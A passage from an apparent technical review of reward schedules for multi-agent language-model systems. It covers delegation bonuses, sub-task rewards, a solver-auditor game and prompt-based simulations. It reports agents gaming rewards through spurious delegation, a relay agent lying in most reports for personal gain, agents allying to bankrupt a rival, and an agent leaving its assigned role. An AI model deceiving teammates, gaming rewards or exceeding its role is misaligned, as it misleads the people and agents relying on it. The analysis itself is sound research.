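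In simulations where contributions were known, individual credit mattered more as teams grew. Shared credit was slightly better with two agents, but with ten agents COSAC reduced the average shortfall in reward from 0.125 to 0.102.

The tests with language models were small. In one, four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with shared credit. When the reward depended on each agent's own correctness, shared credit scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

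In the other test, four 1.7-billion-parameter models acted as planner, implementer, reviewer and finaliser on ten short programming tasks. Only the final program earned a reward, equal to the share of tests it passed. COSAC's average reward during training was 0.948, against 0.867 for shared credit, so its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was 61% smaller. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.051$), and one task accounted for 81% of it. Without that task, COSAC's shortfall was still 24% smaller, but it beat shared credit on fewer than half of the ten tasks.

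It was ahead on four, tied on two and behind on four. In 22 of 30 paired runs both methods reached the same final reward, so the benefit was mostly faster learning. Both experiments measured reward on the problems the teams trained on, so they don't show whether the agents would work together better on new ones.

### Schedules computed by machine

All the schedules so far come from formulas that someone derived for a particular model. A designer can instead have a computer search for a good schedule. This is a two-level problem, because the designer chooses the rewards and the agents then respond to them:

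$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta,\sigma^*)\quad\text{where }\sigma^*\text{ is an equilibrium of the game with rewards }\theta.$$

Here $L$ measures how far the outcome falls short of what the designer wants. Evaluating even one schedule requires computing how the agents would respond to it.

The careless agent from the start of this section shows why the search is hard. If A1 is worth 10, the designer's average profit is 2 when the payment is zero. As the payment rises, the profit falls towards 1.33, because the agent stays careless and the designer pays more for its lucky successes. When the payment reaches 3.33, the agent starts to take care and the profit jumps to 3.33. A search that starts at a payment of 1 and makes small improvements will move towards zero and never find the jump.

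*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the designer learns what rewards to give while the agents are learning to respond. The method calculates how a small change in the rewards would alter the agents' next updates, and how those updates would affect the designer's goal. In one test game, each agent that leaves through a door receives a reward of 10, but only if other agents pull a lever and lose 1 each. The designer can learn to give the agents at the lever slightly more than 1. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on a game about cleaning up shared waste and a simulated economy with taxes. They report that selfish agents learned nearly optimal cooperation in the simpler games.

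*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses one neural network to propose rewards and another, trained beforehand, to predict the equilibrium they would lead to. This prediction replaces the agents' learning. The predictions change smoothly with the rewards, so the first network can learn from them. Once trained, it can propose rewards for a new game without a new search.

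Thoma and colleagues use *correlated equilibria*, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. To get a single prediction when there are several equilibria, they select the most random one, and they allow agents to pass up very small gains.

Thoma and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated two-player games with up to 16 actions per player. In the contract games, the designer saw only the outcome and paid the agents according to it, as in the hidden-effort example. By the predictor's estimate, the contracts raised the designer's payoff by 0.25 on average, in games where an outcome was worth between −5 and 5. When they computed the equilibria exactly, the gain was 0.05, and 48% of the contracts left the designer worse off than with no contract. The first network had probably learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes.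 Under a looser definition of equilibrium, in which agents must decide whether to follow the signal before they see it, the exact gain was 0.20.

The predictor also overstated the gains in the other tests. In a scheduling game, two players chose machines for their jobs and the designer used taxes to spread the load. The predicted reduction in finishing time was 0.34, where a typical job took about 1, but the exact reduction was 0.10. In a third test, the network designed games meant to produce a given pattern of behaviour. It came closer to the target than a simple baseline, but by less than the predictor indicated. Further search from the network's contracts raised the exact gain from 0.05 to 0.29, so its proposals may be more useful as starting points than as finished schedules.

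The method also becomes impractical for large groups, because it has to consider every combination of actions. Ten agents with 16 options each have about a trillion combinations.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by assuming that the agents don't affect one another. Each agent plans its own series of moves. The designer can give each agent extra rewards for particular actions in particular situations, and the designer's own payoff depends on what all the agents do. The algorithm adjusts the rewards and the agents' plans together, and penalizes any plan that is not the agent's best response. If several plans are equally good for an agent, it picks the one the designer prefers.

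Wei and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, a schedule that no small change improves. This guarantee is weak because a stationary point can be worse than the best schedule. In their example, the leader gets 5 if one of two followers changes its destination and 6 if both do. It has to pay follower 1 at least 1 to change and follower 2 at least 2. The best schedule pays only follower 1 and leaves the leader with 4. Paying only follower 2, or paying both, leaves it with 3, and paying nobody leaves it with 0, but these three schedules are stationary points too.

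The experiment used two simulated robots on a grid of 36 squares. Each robot preferred a goal worth 10 to it, while the leader wanted them both to go to goals worth 8. Wei and colleagues ran the algorithm from three starting points with the same initial payments. When the robots' initial plans already suited the leader, its final payoff after costs was 8.94. When the robots started from their own best plans, which is closer to what a real designer would face, the leader's payoff was 0.07. A mixed start gave 1.75. A designer could try many starting points and keep the best schedule, but the proof doesn't show how many would be enough.

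## Training experiments with rewards for sub-tasks

Three projects from 2026 trained language models with rewards for more than the final result. Moonshot rewarded its model Kimi K2.5 for delegating work and withdrew that reward as training went on. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon kept their sub-task rewards fixed. A group at Princeton University repeatedly changed the rewards while two agents adapted to them.

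### Temporary rewards for delegating

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training only the orchestrator, the model that divides up the work. The sub-agents it launches are copies of an earlier version of the model, with fixed weights. Moonshot fixed them because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents did good work. This reduces the problem to identifying which of the orchestrator's decisions were good.

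Moonshot adds two bonuses, $\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}$ and $\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$, to the reward for the final result. The $r_{\text{parallel}}$ term rewards the orchestrator for launching sub-agents, whether or not they save time. It is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator defaults to doing everything itself.

Suppose an untrained orchestrator solves 40% of tasks when it works alone and 30% when it delegates, but would solve 60% by delegating if it had more practice. If the only reward is 1 for each solved task, working alone earns more at first, so training makes delegation rarer and the orchestrator never gets the practice. A bonus of 0.2 for launching sub-agents raises the average reward for delegating to 0.5, above the 0.4 for working alone, which is enough to keep the orchestrator delegating.

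An orchestrator can collect the bonus by launching many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, a problem Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The $r_{\text{finish}}$ term discourages this by rewarding the share of sub-agents that complete their assignments. This protection is only partial, because the orchestrator writes the assignments and could make them trivially easy.

Both bonuses can also lead the orchestrator to delegate tasks it would do better alone. If working alone succeeds 80% of the time and delegating succeeds 70% of the time, a bonus of 0.2 still gives delegating the higher average reward. Moonshot therefore lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero by the end of training. Lowering them too early would cause a different problem. If the weights in the earlier example reached zero while delegating still succeeded less than 40% of the time, training would push the orchestrator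 back to working alone. Potential-based shaping doesn't have to be phased out, because its extra rewards cancel out within each run.

Two other features of the training favoured delegation. Moonshot wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searches across many independent sources, although the prompts never told the orchestrator to delegate. It also set the limit in critical steps, which it defines as

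$$\sum_{t}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number sub-agent $i$ takes. Only the slowest sub-agent in each stage counts. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage uses 41 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into four equal parts reduces this to 11, although the total work is the same. Launching extra sub-agents on trivial jobs saves nothing.

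The launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's product site, shows accuracy and the number of sub-agents at work rising together during training, while Moonshot was withdrawing the bonuses. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the trained team scored 78.4% and the same model working alone scored 60.6%. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many separate facts, the scores were 79.0% and 72.7%, and the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from sub-agents letting the team read more text, since a single agent scored 74.9% when it cleared its history after its context window (the text a model can take in at once) filled up.

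These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward schedule. Isolating it would require a training run without one or both bonuses. Zhang points out that Moonshot has not published such comparisons, or enough detail for others to reproduce the training. The bonuses, the step limit and the choice of tasks all encouraged the same behavior, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

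*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, provides a hint that running more sub-agents does not always save more time. It used several models as orchestrators and measured how many sub-agents each kept running at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 kept the most running, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer. Kimi K2.5 might have kept launching sub-agents out of habit after the bonus for doing so ended, but many other differences between the two models could also explain the result.

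Some designers include rewards for sub-tasks in a fixed sum. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds together rewards for a correct answer, a valid output format, parallel and varied use of tools, and efficiency. The format reward doesn't depend on the answer, so a run that ends in a wrong answer can still earn it.

### Rewarding each agent for its own sub-task

Fixed sub-agents can't get better at their work. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train all the agents together instead. The same model acts at every level. Any agent can launch copies of itself to work on sub-tasks, and those copies can launch more. An agent with task $X$ receives

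$$R(X)=s(X)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c\in C(X)}s(c),$$

where $s(X)$ is its own success, between 0 and 1, and $C(X)$ is the set of sub-tasks it delegated. The second term is a bonus for the average success of those sub-tasks, and is zero if the agent delegated nothing. With $\lambda=0.4$, an agent that solves its task with the help of three successful sub-agents receives 1.4. If it fails although two of the three succeeded, it receives 0.27.

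Sub-agents usually outnumber the agent at the top, so their attempts could dominate the training. Gandhi and colleagues correct for this by giving each level of delegation the same total weight. With one top agent and nine sub-agents, the top agent's attempt counts as much as the nine sub-agents' attempts combined.

The formula requires a measure of success for every sub-task. In TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game in which agents make complicated items from simpler ones, a program can check exactly whether a sub-agent has made the item it was asked for. In the other two benchmarks, another model, GPT-5-mini, judges the sub-agents' work. If individual sub-tasks are not judged, the result of the whole task can serve as the measure for every sub-agent. As with any shared reward, a sub-agent that does poor work then still gets the full reward when the team succeeds.

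Gandhi and colleagues measured how much this substitute reduced success in the crafting game. After 100 training updates, agents rewarded for their own sub-tasks solved 89% of test tasks, while agents rewarded only for the final result solved 79%. Without the equal weighting of levels, the figures were 75% and 61%, so the weighting raised success slightly more than the sub-task rewards did. This comparison is the cleanest evidence from the three projects that sub-task rewards improve results, because the model, the tasks and the tools were the same in all four versions. But it comes from a game with perfect checks, and Gandhi and colleagues give only one success rate per version, without a margin of error.

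The headline results compare recursive agents with a single agent that also went through training but could not delegate.

| Benchmark | Model | How sub-tasks are checked | $\lambda$ | Single agent | Recursive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Exactly | 0 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Oolong-Real (questions about very long transcripts) | Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | By a judge model | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
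| DeepDive (web research) | Qwen3, 4 billion | By a judge model | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The agents trained only on medium-difficulty crafting tasks, but the recursive ones also solved 88% of the hard tasks, compared with 20% for the single agent. Extra attempts don't explain the gap. Even with 25 tries at each hard task, the single agent solved only 48% of them at least once, and it used about twice as many steps in total as the recursive agents.

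But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. The recursive agents had different instructions, which in the crafting game described delegation as "highly recommended". They could also read far more text in total, since each sub-agent started with an empty context window. On an easier task, finding a single relevant email, the recursive agents learned faster at first but ended up no better than the single agent. Delegating can also be slow. The recursive agents took about 18 times as long as the single agent on the DeepDive questions that both solved.

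Training on two of the three benchmarks included no bonus for delegating, because the untrained model already delegated often enough to learn from it. Moonshot also rewarded agents for working in parallel, but training on these three benchmarks did not. In the crafting game, 84% of launched agents still ran alongside others, compared with 2% on DeepDive, where most steps depend on earlier answers. A model that already delegates may therefore need no bonus to learn when parallel work helps, at least if its instructions explain how to run agents in parallel.

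Small changes to the formula for a bonus can matter a great deal. In one crafting experiment, Gandhi and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.4 but rewarded the number of successful sub-agents instead of their success rate. Ten easy sub-tasks then earned an agent 4, compared with 1 for its own task. The agents learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary work, and their success rate fell sharply after 40 updates. Rewarding the success rate prevented this because it capped the bonus at 0.4. An agent could still collect the full 0.4 with one trivial sub-task, but training remained stable for the 50 updates of the experiment. Gandhi and colleagues did not compare this bonus with no bonus, so its benefit is unknown.

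### A solver and an auditor

The agents in a delegating team all gain when the task succeeds, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents with conflicting rewards. A solver produces an answer, and an auditor decides whether to have it checked. An answer is "aligned" if it is what the designer wanted, and "misaligned" if, for example, it is persuasive but wrong.

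Let $p$ be the probability that the solver's answer is aligned, and $q$ the probability that the auditor has it checked. In the basic model, a check always reveals the truth. The solver receives $r_A$ unless a check catches a misaligned answer, in which case it receives a lower amount, $r_M$. It also gains $\Omega$ from every misaligned answer, which represents the pull of ordinary training towards confident guesses. An aligned answer therefore earns $r_A$, while a misaligned one earns $r_A-q(r_A-r_M)+\Omega$ on average. The difference is the solver's margin,

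$$I_1=q\,(r_A-r_M)-\Omega.$$

If it is positive, alignment is the better choice for the solver.

The auditor receives $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a misaligned answer and loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging an aligned one. Every check also costs it $r_{\text{audit}}$. The auditor earns nothing if it does not audit, so its margin is

$$I_2=(1-p)\,r_{\text{catch}}-p\,r_{\text{fp}}-r_{\text{audit}}=r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}-p\,(r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}).$$

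No equilibrium exists in which both agents always do the same thing, provided that the penalty for getting caught outweighs $\Omega$ and that catching a misaligned answer is worth the cost of a check. If the solver is always aligned, the auditor saves money by stopping its checks. Once the checks stop, the solver gains $\Omega$ by misaligning, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and steady auditing makes the solver return to alignment. In equilibrium, both agents must therefore mix their choices, and an agent will mix only if its margin is zero. Setting both margins to zero gives

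$$p^*=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}},\qquad q^*=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}.$$

For example, if the solver has $r_A=1$, $r_M=-1$ and $\Omega=0.5$, and the auditor has $r_{\text{catch}}=1$, $r_{\text{fp}}=0.5$ and $r_{\text{audit}}=0.1$, then in equilibrium 60% of answers are aligned and the auditor checks 25% of all answers.

Each agent's behaviour depends on the other's rewards. Lowering $r_M$ to $-3$ doubles the gap between the solver's two rewards, but the share of aligned answers stays at 60%, while the share of checked answers falls to 12.5%. To get more aligned answers, the designer has to reward the auditor. Raising $r_{\text{catch}}$ to 4 increases the aligned share to 87%. Economists call this result the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts,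 but offenders responded to the penalties more than it predicts.

Even a well-chosen equilibrium may not last, because agents that drift away from it do not settle back. Suppose the aligned share in the first example drifts up from 60% to 70%. The auditor's margin falls to $-0.15$, so it starts to check less often. When it checks fewer than 25% of answers, the solver's margin also becomes negative and the aligned share starts to fall. Once the share drops below 60%, auditing becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle continues. If each probability changes in proportion to its agent's margin, the pair circles the equilibrium without reaching it. If both agents update simultaneously in finite steps, the circles grow wider.

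The designer would prefer a different outcome, in which every answer is aligned and nobody spends money on checks. No fixed schedule makes this an equilibrium if $\Omega$ is above zero. But agents in training change their behaviour gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards as training proceeds to keep the pair close to that outcome.

### Changing the rewards during training

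In the experiment, the solver and auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model for programming. The solver either wrote a program for a short coding task or abstained. The auditor then either wrote one test meant to fail if the program had a bug or abstained. Agarwal and colleagues ran the benchmark's own tests to check whether the program was correct.

A score separate from the agents' training rewards measured each outcome's value to the designer. A correct program that the auditor did not flag scored 1, a wrong program that the auditor caught scored 0.5, and an abstention by the solver scored 0.1. A false alarm scored $-0.3$, and an undetected wrong program scored $-1$.

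An automatic search then chose among eight reward schedules. Some, for example, rewarded the solver more for abstaining, while others rewarded the auditor more for finding bugs. In each of 80 rounds, the search picked a schedule, trained the solver and the auditor for 75 updates each, and measured the designer's score on fresh samples. It used Thompson sampling, a method that usually picks the option with the best recent results but sometimes tries one whose results are less certain.

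With the adaptive schedule, the share of answers that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on 200 held-out tasks. That final share was 52% lower than the 59.8% for the best of the three main baselines, a pair trained only on the default schedule from the same set of eight. Training on rewards of 0 and 1 ended at 60.8%, and training the solver alone ended at 62.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, 56.8% of answers were wrong programs after adaptive training, 32% lower than the 84.0% after training on the 0-and-1 rewards.

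Much of this improvement comes from the solver attempting fewer tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues prevented the trained solver from abstaining, it failed 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, about the same as the untrained model's rate of wrong programs. The solver did choose well which tasks to skip, because it failed 99% of those when forced to answer them. When forced to answer the held-out tasks, it failed 58% overall and 86% of those it would have skipped.

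On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver wrote fewer wrong programs, but it also completed fewer tasks than the solver trained on 0-and-1 rewards. Together with its auditor, it scored lower on the designer's scale than even the untrained pair. This is partly because the scale gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for an abstention, so a pair whose solver often submits wrong programs can outscore one whose solver often abstains, if the auditor catches enough of the errors.

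A solver trained alone learned to abstain on almost every task, but only when abstaining earned a reward. In the main solver-only run, a correct program earned 1 and everything else, including abstaining, earned 0, and the solver kept attempting tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining to 0.1, the solver abstained on 97.5% of the held-out tasks and solved 1.5%. On LiveCodeBench, it abstained on all 400 tasks.

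This collapse was a failure of learning, because always abstaining was not the best policy, even with the 0.1 reward. A solver that maximised its average reward would attempt any task it had more than a 10% chance of solving. The collapse probably happened because the training method compares eight answers to the same task and rescales the differences between their rewards. If the solver fails seven times and abstains once, the abstention gets the same rescaled advantage as a correct answer would have. On hard tasks, training would then reinforce abstaining as strongly as it reinforces a single correct answer, despite the smaller reward.

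The run on the fixed default schedule went wrong differently, with the auditor abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. This schedule gave the solver 0.1 for an undetected wrong program, the same as for abstaining, so without an active auditor the solver lost nothing by guessing. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's abstentions to the solver's progress, which they say left fewer bugs to find, but most of the solver's programs on the held-out tasks were still wrong. The difficulty of writing a valid test may have mattered more, because the schedule took 2 from the auditor for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but gave it only 1 for a successful catch.

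This run is evidence that a plausible fixed schedule can lead to a bad result, but it doesn't match the cycle in the theory. Under the theory, the auditor should have started checking again when so many programs were wrong, but a learner that has almost stopped writing tests rarely discovers that they have become worthwhile. A more direct test of the theory would be to take the pair trained on the adaptive schedule, continue training it on a fixed schedule and see whether its behaviour deteriorates.

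The experiment also doesn't show whether the search was useful. By the end, its estimates for the eight schedules differed by less than 0.02, and it had used each schedule between 8 and 11 times. Switching schedules at random, or using a fixed schedule with the same average rewards, might have worked just as well. Weighted by how often the search used each schedule, the solver's average reward was about 0.17 for abstaining and about 0.02 for an undetected wrong program, whereas the default schedule gave 0.1 for both. Agarwal and colleagues tested neither alternative, and they ran each main version only once.

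Changing the reward schedule less often seemed to help. With about the same total training, 40 long rounds gave a better final result than 80, and 160 short rounds gave a worse one, though each setting was again run only once. If the schedule changes before the agents have adapted to it, the measured score reflects earlier rewards as well as the current ones.

### Fixed, withdrawn and adaptive schedules

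| Project | Rewards beyond the final result | How they changed | Test of the schedule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Launching sub-agents, and sub-agents finishing their work | Fell to zero during training | None published |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Each agent's own sub-task, with a bonus for delegated work in one benchmark | Fixed | Own sub-task rewards against final result only: 89% and 79% solved |
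| Agarwal and colleagues | Abstaining and finding bugs, with penalties for getting caught and for false alarms | A new choice from eight schedules each round | Adaptive against two fixed schedules: 29% wrong programs against 60% and 61% |

A temporary reward suits a habit that agents need help to start but that will bring its own reward later. The designer has to decide when to remove it, and Moonshot's published results don't show how sensitive training is to that timing. A fixed reward is simpler and suits sub-tasks that a verifier can check reliably, but it stays in place throughout training, which gives agents more time to exploit a mistake in the formula.

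An adaptive schedule suits agents whose behaviour changes what the other agents should do. The designer has to measure the desired outcome after every round. In the solver-auditor experiment, these measurements took about a third of the computing time set aside for the main run. The designer's scoring also has to be right, because a search over schedules will also optimise for any flaws in it.

Nobody has compared the three approaches on the same task, so they can't be ranked from these results. A designer could also combine them, for example by rewarding sub-tasks throughout training and withdrawing only the bonus for delegating.

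### Whether training moved agents to a chosen route

The three projects changed how agents worked. None of them did something related but harder, which is to give agents two workable ways to reach the same result and then use rewards to move them to one chosen beforehand.

Moonshot's orchestrator delegated more as training progressed, but there was no run without the bonus, so the tasks and the step limit could explain the increase. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with rewarding the number of successful sub-agents is better evidence of cause and effect because it changed one term of the reward and kept everything else the same. The new reward led agents to create many sub-tasks that they would not otherwise have attempted and that the designer did not want. As a result, they solved fewer of the original tasks.

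Their work on long transcripts comes closest to rewarding a chosen method. An agent could answer a question by reading the text or by searching it for words. The judge model had instructions to fail any sub-agent that relied on word searches, even if its answer was correct. The recursive agents learned to divide the text and read it, while the single agent learned to rely on searches. But the recursive agents' prompt also told them not to use word searches, and the single agent couldn't fit a whole transcript into its context window during training. Comparing a judge that checked only the answer with one that also checked the method would have separated the effect of the reward from these other influences.

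In the solver-auditor experiment, the adaptive schedule led the solver to abstain instead of guessing. The designer wanted this change, but abstaining doesn't solve the task, so it is not another way to reach the goal.

A crafting game would be a convenient place to test directly whether rewards for sub-tasks change how agents reach a goal. The designer could give an item two recipes of similar difficulty, then reward the intermediate items of recipe A in one set of runs and those of recipe B in another. If a larger share of agents used the rewarded recipe in each set, while the success rate stayed about the same, the rewards would have changed which recipe they used. Continuing training without the rewards would then show whether the preference remained.

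## Experiments with agents told what each sub-task pays

A designer who can't retrain a model can still tell it in the prompt what each sub-task pays. Belotti and colleagues found that promising models money did not make them more accurate, but those models could not choose their tasks. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave small groups of language models such choices. They kept the models' weights fixed and described the rules and payoffs in the prompts. Four of their fifteen simulations are relevant to rewards for sub-tasks.

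### Badly paid steps

Three agents share a project with three mandatory steps, each with a stated reward and duration. In each of five rounds the agents speak in a fixed order, so the later ones know what the earlier ones have claimed. An agent can claim one step or pass. The project succeeds if each step has exactly one owner by the end of the fifth round.

In their prompts, Huang and colleagues described the agents as energetic, self-confident and reward-seeking, and asked them to consider the system's interest. In conditions C3 to C6, they also warned the agents that the system would fail if any step was left unassigned. They ran each condition three times.

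| Condition | Reward per unit of time, steps 1 to 3 | Warning about failure | Failed runs out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.25, 2, 1 | No | 2 |
| C2 | 0.67, 1, 1.5 | No | 1 |
| C3 | 1.25, 2, 1 | Yes | 1 |
| C4 | 0.67, 1, 1.5 | Yes | 0 |
| C5 | 1.25, 2, 0.25 | Yes | 2 |
| C6 | 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Yes | 3 |

All three runs of C6 failed, although the agents knew that a single unclaimed step would mean failure. According to Huang and colleagues, agents put off claiming the steps with low rewards, hoping another agent would accept them.

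This is not obviously in the agents' own interest. If a failed project pays nobody and one step worth 1 is left, the last agent to speak in the fifth round gets 1 by claiming that step and nothing by passing. Waiting makes sense only while another agent might still claim the step.

Economists call this kind of standoff the volunteer's dilemma. *Coopshift* (2026) uses a version with three players, in which everyone receives a benefit if at least one player volunteers, but each volunteer bears a cost. In the pure equilibria, exactly one player volunteers. In another equilibrium, which can arise when the players can't settle who that is, each volunteers at random. The chance that nobody volunteers is then 4% if the cost is an eighth of the benefit, and 82% if it is seven eighths. A worse-paid step can therefore cause more failures even when every agent would rather do it than see the project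 fail. Huang and colleagues' agents should have found it easier to avoid such failures, because they spoke in turn and had five rounds.

There were too few runs to establish that pay made the difference. C3 and C6 had four failures between them in six runs, and chance alone would put three of the four in C6 20% of the time. Pooling conditions strengthens the evidence slightly. Among the runs with a warning, one of six failed when the pay was moderately unequal (C3 and C4), and five of six failed when at least one step paid 0.25 (C5 and C6). A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

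It is also unclear which feature of the pay mattered. Huang and colleagues measure inequality by the gap between the best and worst rates and describe C5 and C6 as increasing it, but the gap in C6 is 1, the same as in C3. Between C3 and C6, the ratio of the best rate to the worst rose from two to five, and the number of badly paid steps changed. Total pay also fell from 13 to 7, so the whole project was worth less to the agents.

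The obvious fix is to make pay proportional to difficulty, as in the treasure-hunt game. In C5, the steps take 4, 2 and 4 units of time and pay 5, 4 and 1. Paying 4, 2 and 4 instead would make every step pay 1 per unit of time and keep the total at 10. Raising every step to the current best rate, 2 per unit of time, would mean paying 8, 4 and 8, which doubles the total.

Huang and colleagues did not test this repair, and it might not quite suit their game. Each agent can hold only one step, so an agent with no other use for its time would compare total rewards and avoid the step that pays 2. For such agents, the equal division would be 3.33 per step. Running both versions would show whether the models respond to the rate or the total.

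### A bonus after the first stage

In the second simulation, agents A, B and C compete for one graphics processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Computing costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the lower rate, and receives a $500 bonus for completing that stage. The bonus covers the second stage at the lower rate ($120) but not at the higher rate ($600).

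The queue started in the order A, B, C, and an agent that finished a stage went to the back. It could also do one other agent a favour by moving that agent to the front. Favours were free in one version and cost $80 in the other.

Under these rules, favours are more useful than they first appear. Without favours, all three agents complete their first stages in 18 hours. That leaves two hours at the cheap rate, which is too few for a second stage, and no agent can afford the expensive rate. The next table compares this outcome, worked out from the rules, with the patterns that Huang and colleagues describe.

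| Favours | Stages completed in the cheap hours | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | A's first, B's first, C's first | 0 |
| Free | A's first, C's first, A's second, C's second | 2 |
| $80 each | A's first, C's first, A's second | 1 |

In four of six runs, A used a favour after its first stage. It never used one on B, which was next in line anyway. In some logs, A described C as an ally with whom it could share the remaining cheap hours. In others, it saw no gain for itself but liked the idea of unsettling its competitors. C moved A to the front in four runs and B in two. In one log, C reasoned that returning the favour would "solidify a powerful alliance" and bankrupt B.

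Huang and colleagues call the alliance a monopoly and report fewer monopolisation failures with the $80 fee. They define such a failure as some agents using up all the cheap hours while another can't finish. With the fee, the alliance broke up once A had finished, because A had no reason to pay for another favour. Four cheap hours remained, enough for C's second stage, but B was ahead of C in the queue with a stage that needed six. The fee thus prevented a monopoly by leaving cheap hours unused, and the agents finished one job fewer.

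C's behaviour also made little financial sense when there was a fee, because it paid $80 to help A and could have foreseen that it would get nothing back. The alliance looks more like a habit of returning favours than a calculation of profit, although the published results don't show how many of the six runs had the fee.

The bonus was $500 in every run, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. A bonus of $600 would have let all three agents finish in the original queue order by buying their second stages at the expensive rate. They would still have had a reason to trade favours, since a cheap second stage saves $480.

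### False reports from a relay

The third simulation gave one agent information that another needed. In each round, a coordinator picked four squares on a grid and told agent 1 their values, which ranged from −1 to 2. Agent 1 passed the squares and values on to agent 2, which couldn't check them. Agent 2 then chose a square, and agent 1 took one of those left. Both agents had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

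Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of agent 1's 128 reports were false. The share of false reports in each run ranged from 38% to 75%. Most commonly, agent 1 reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

In one round, the squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and −1. Agent 1 reported the 1 as a 2 and the 2 as a 0, so agent 2 took the 1 and left the 2 for agent 1. If agent 1 had reported honestly, agent 2 would have scored 2 and agent 1 would have scored 1, but the team's total would still have been 3.

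The lie raised agent 1's own score from 1 to 2 and left the team's unchanged, so agent 1 was doing what its instructions rewarded. The designer could remove this incentive by letting agent 1 choose first or by scoring only the team's total. Without a run that does this, it is impossible to tell how many of the false reports were self-serving and how many were mistakes. The rate of false reports is also a poor measure of the damage, because agent 1 needs only one lie per round to misdirect agent 2.

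An agent that advises others on which lemmas look promising would be in a similar position if it also competed for the rewards on those lemmas.

### Leaving an assigned role

The fourth simulation was a warehouse in which a Picker brought items from the shelves to a buffer and a Packer shipped them. An agent earned 10 points for each operation it completed and lost 0.1 points for each second it was idle. The Packer worked faster than the Picker, so it kept running out of items, and only the name of its role discouraged it from fetching more itself.

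With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Packer fetched items in nine of ten runs, from the start in four and from the second item in five. With GPT-4o mini, it kept to its role in all ten runs, even when its score fell as low as −18.8. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from comparing two models, not two reward schedules.

Huang and colleagues attribute the role changes to the idling penalty, and the Packer mentions the points it was losing in some of its logs. But every run had the penalty, so the 10 points for an extra operation might have been enough to cause the changes without it. In their summary, they also attribute the changes to shared rewards, although each agent earned its own score.

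A Packer that leaves its role may speed up the work, for example by fetching the next item when it has nothing to pack. It may also waste effort, as in one log where a Packer raced to intercept an item that the Picker was already collecting. The experiment counted role changes but did not measure their effect on how much the warehouse shipped.

### Responding to pay or playing a part

A model whose prompt describes it as reward-seeking may turn down badly paid work because of the pay, or because that is how such a character would behave. All six conditions of the task experiment used this persona, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

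Another simulation by Huang and colleagues suggests that the persona could matter a great deal. Three sellers of identical goods set prices for ten rounds under the same payoff rules. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised long-term thinking, and in three of five when it also described the sellers as patient and reward-seeking.

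Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, varied personas and payoffs separately. Four agents, playing an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, made choices in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs made polluting, combined with the other roles' corresponding choices, an equilibrium. Agents with personas almost never reached that equilibrium, even when given the full payoff table. Without personas but with the table, two Qwen models reached it 65% to 90% of the time, while the Llama and Mistral models still did not. All four models were small and open, so larger ones might weigh the payoffs differently.

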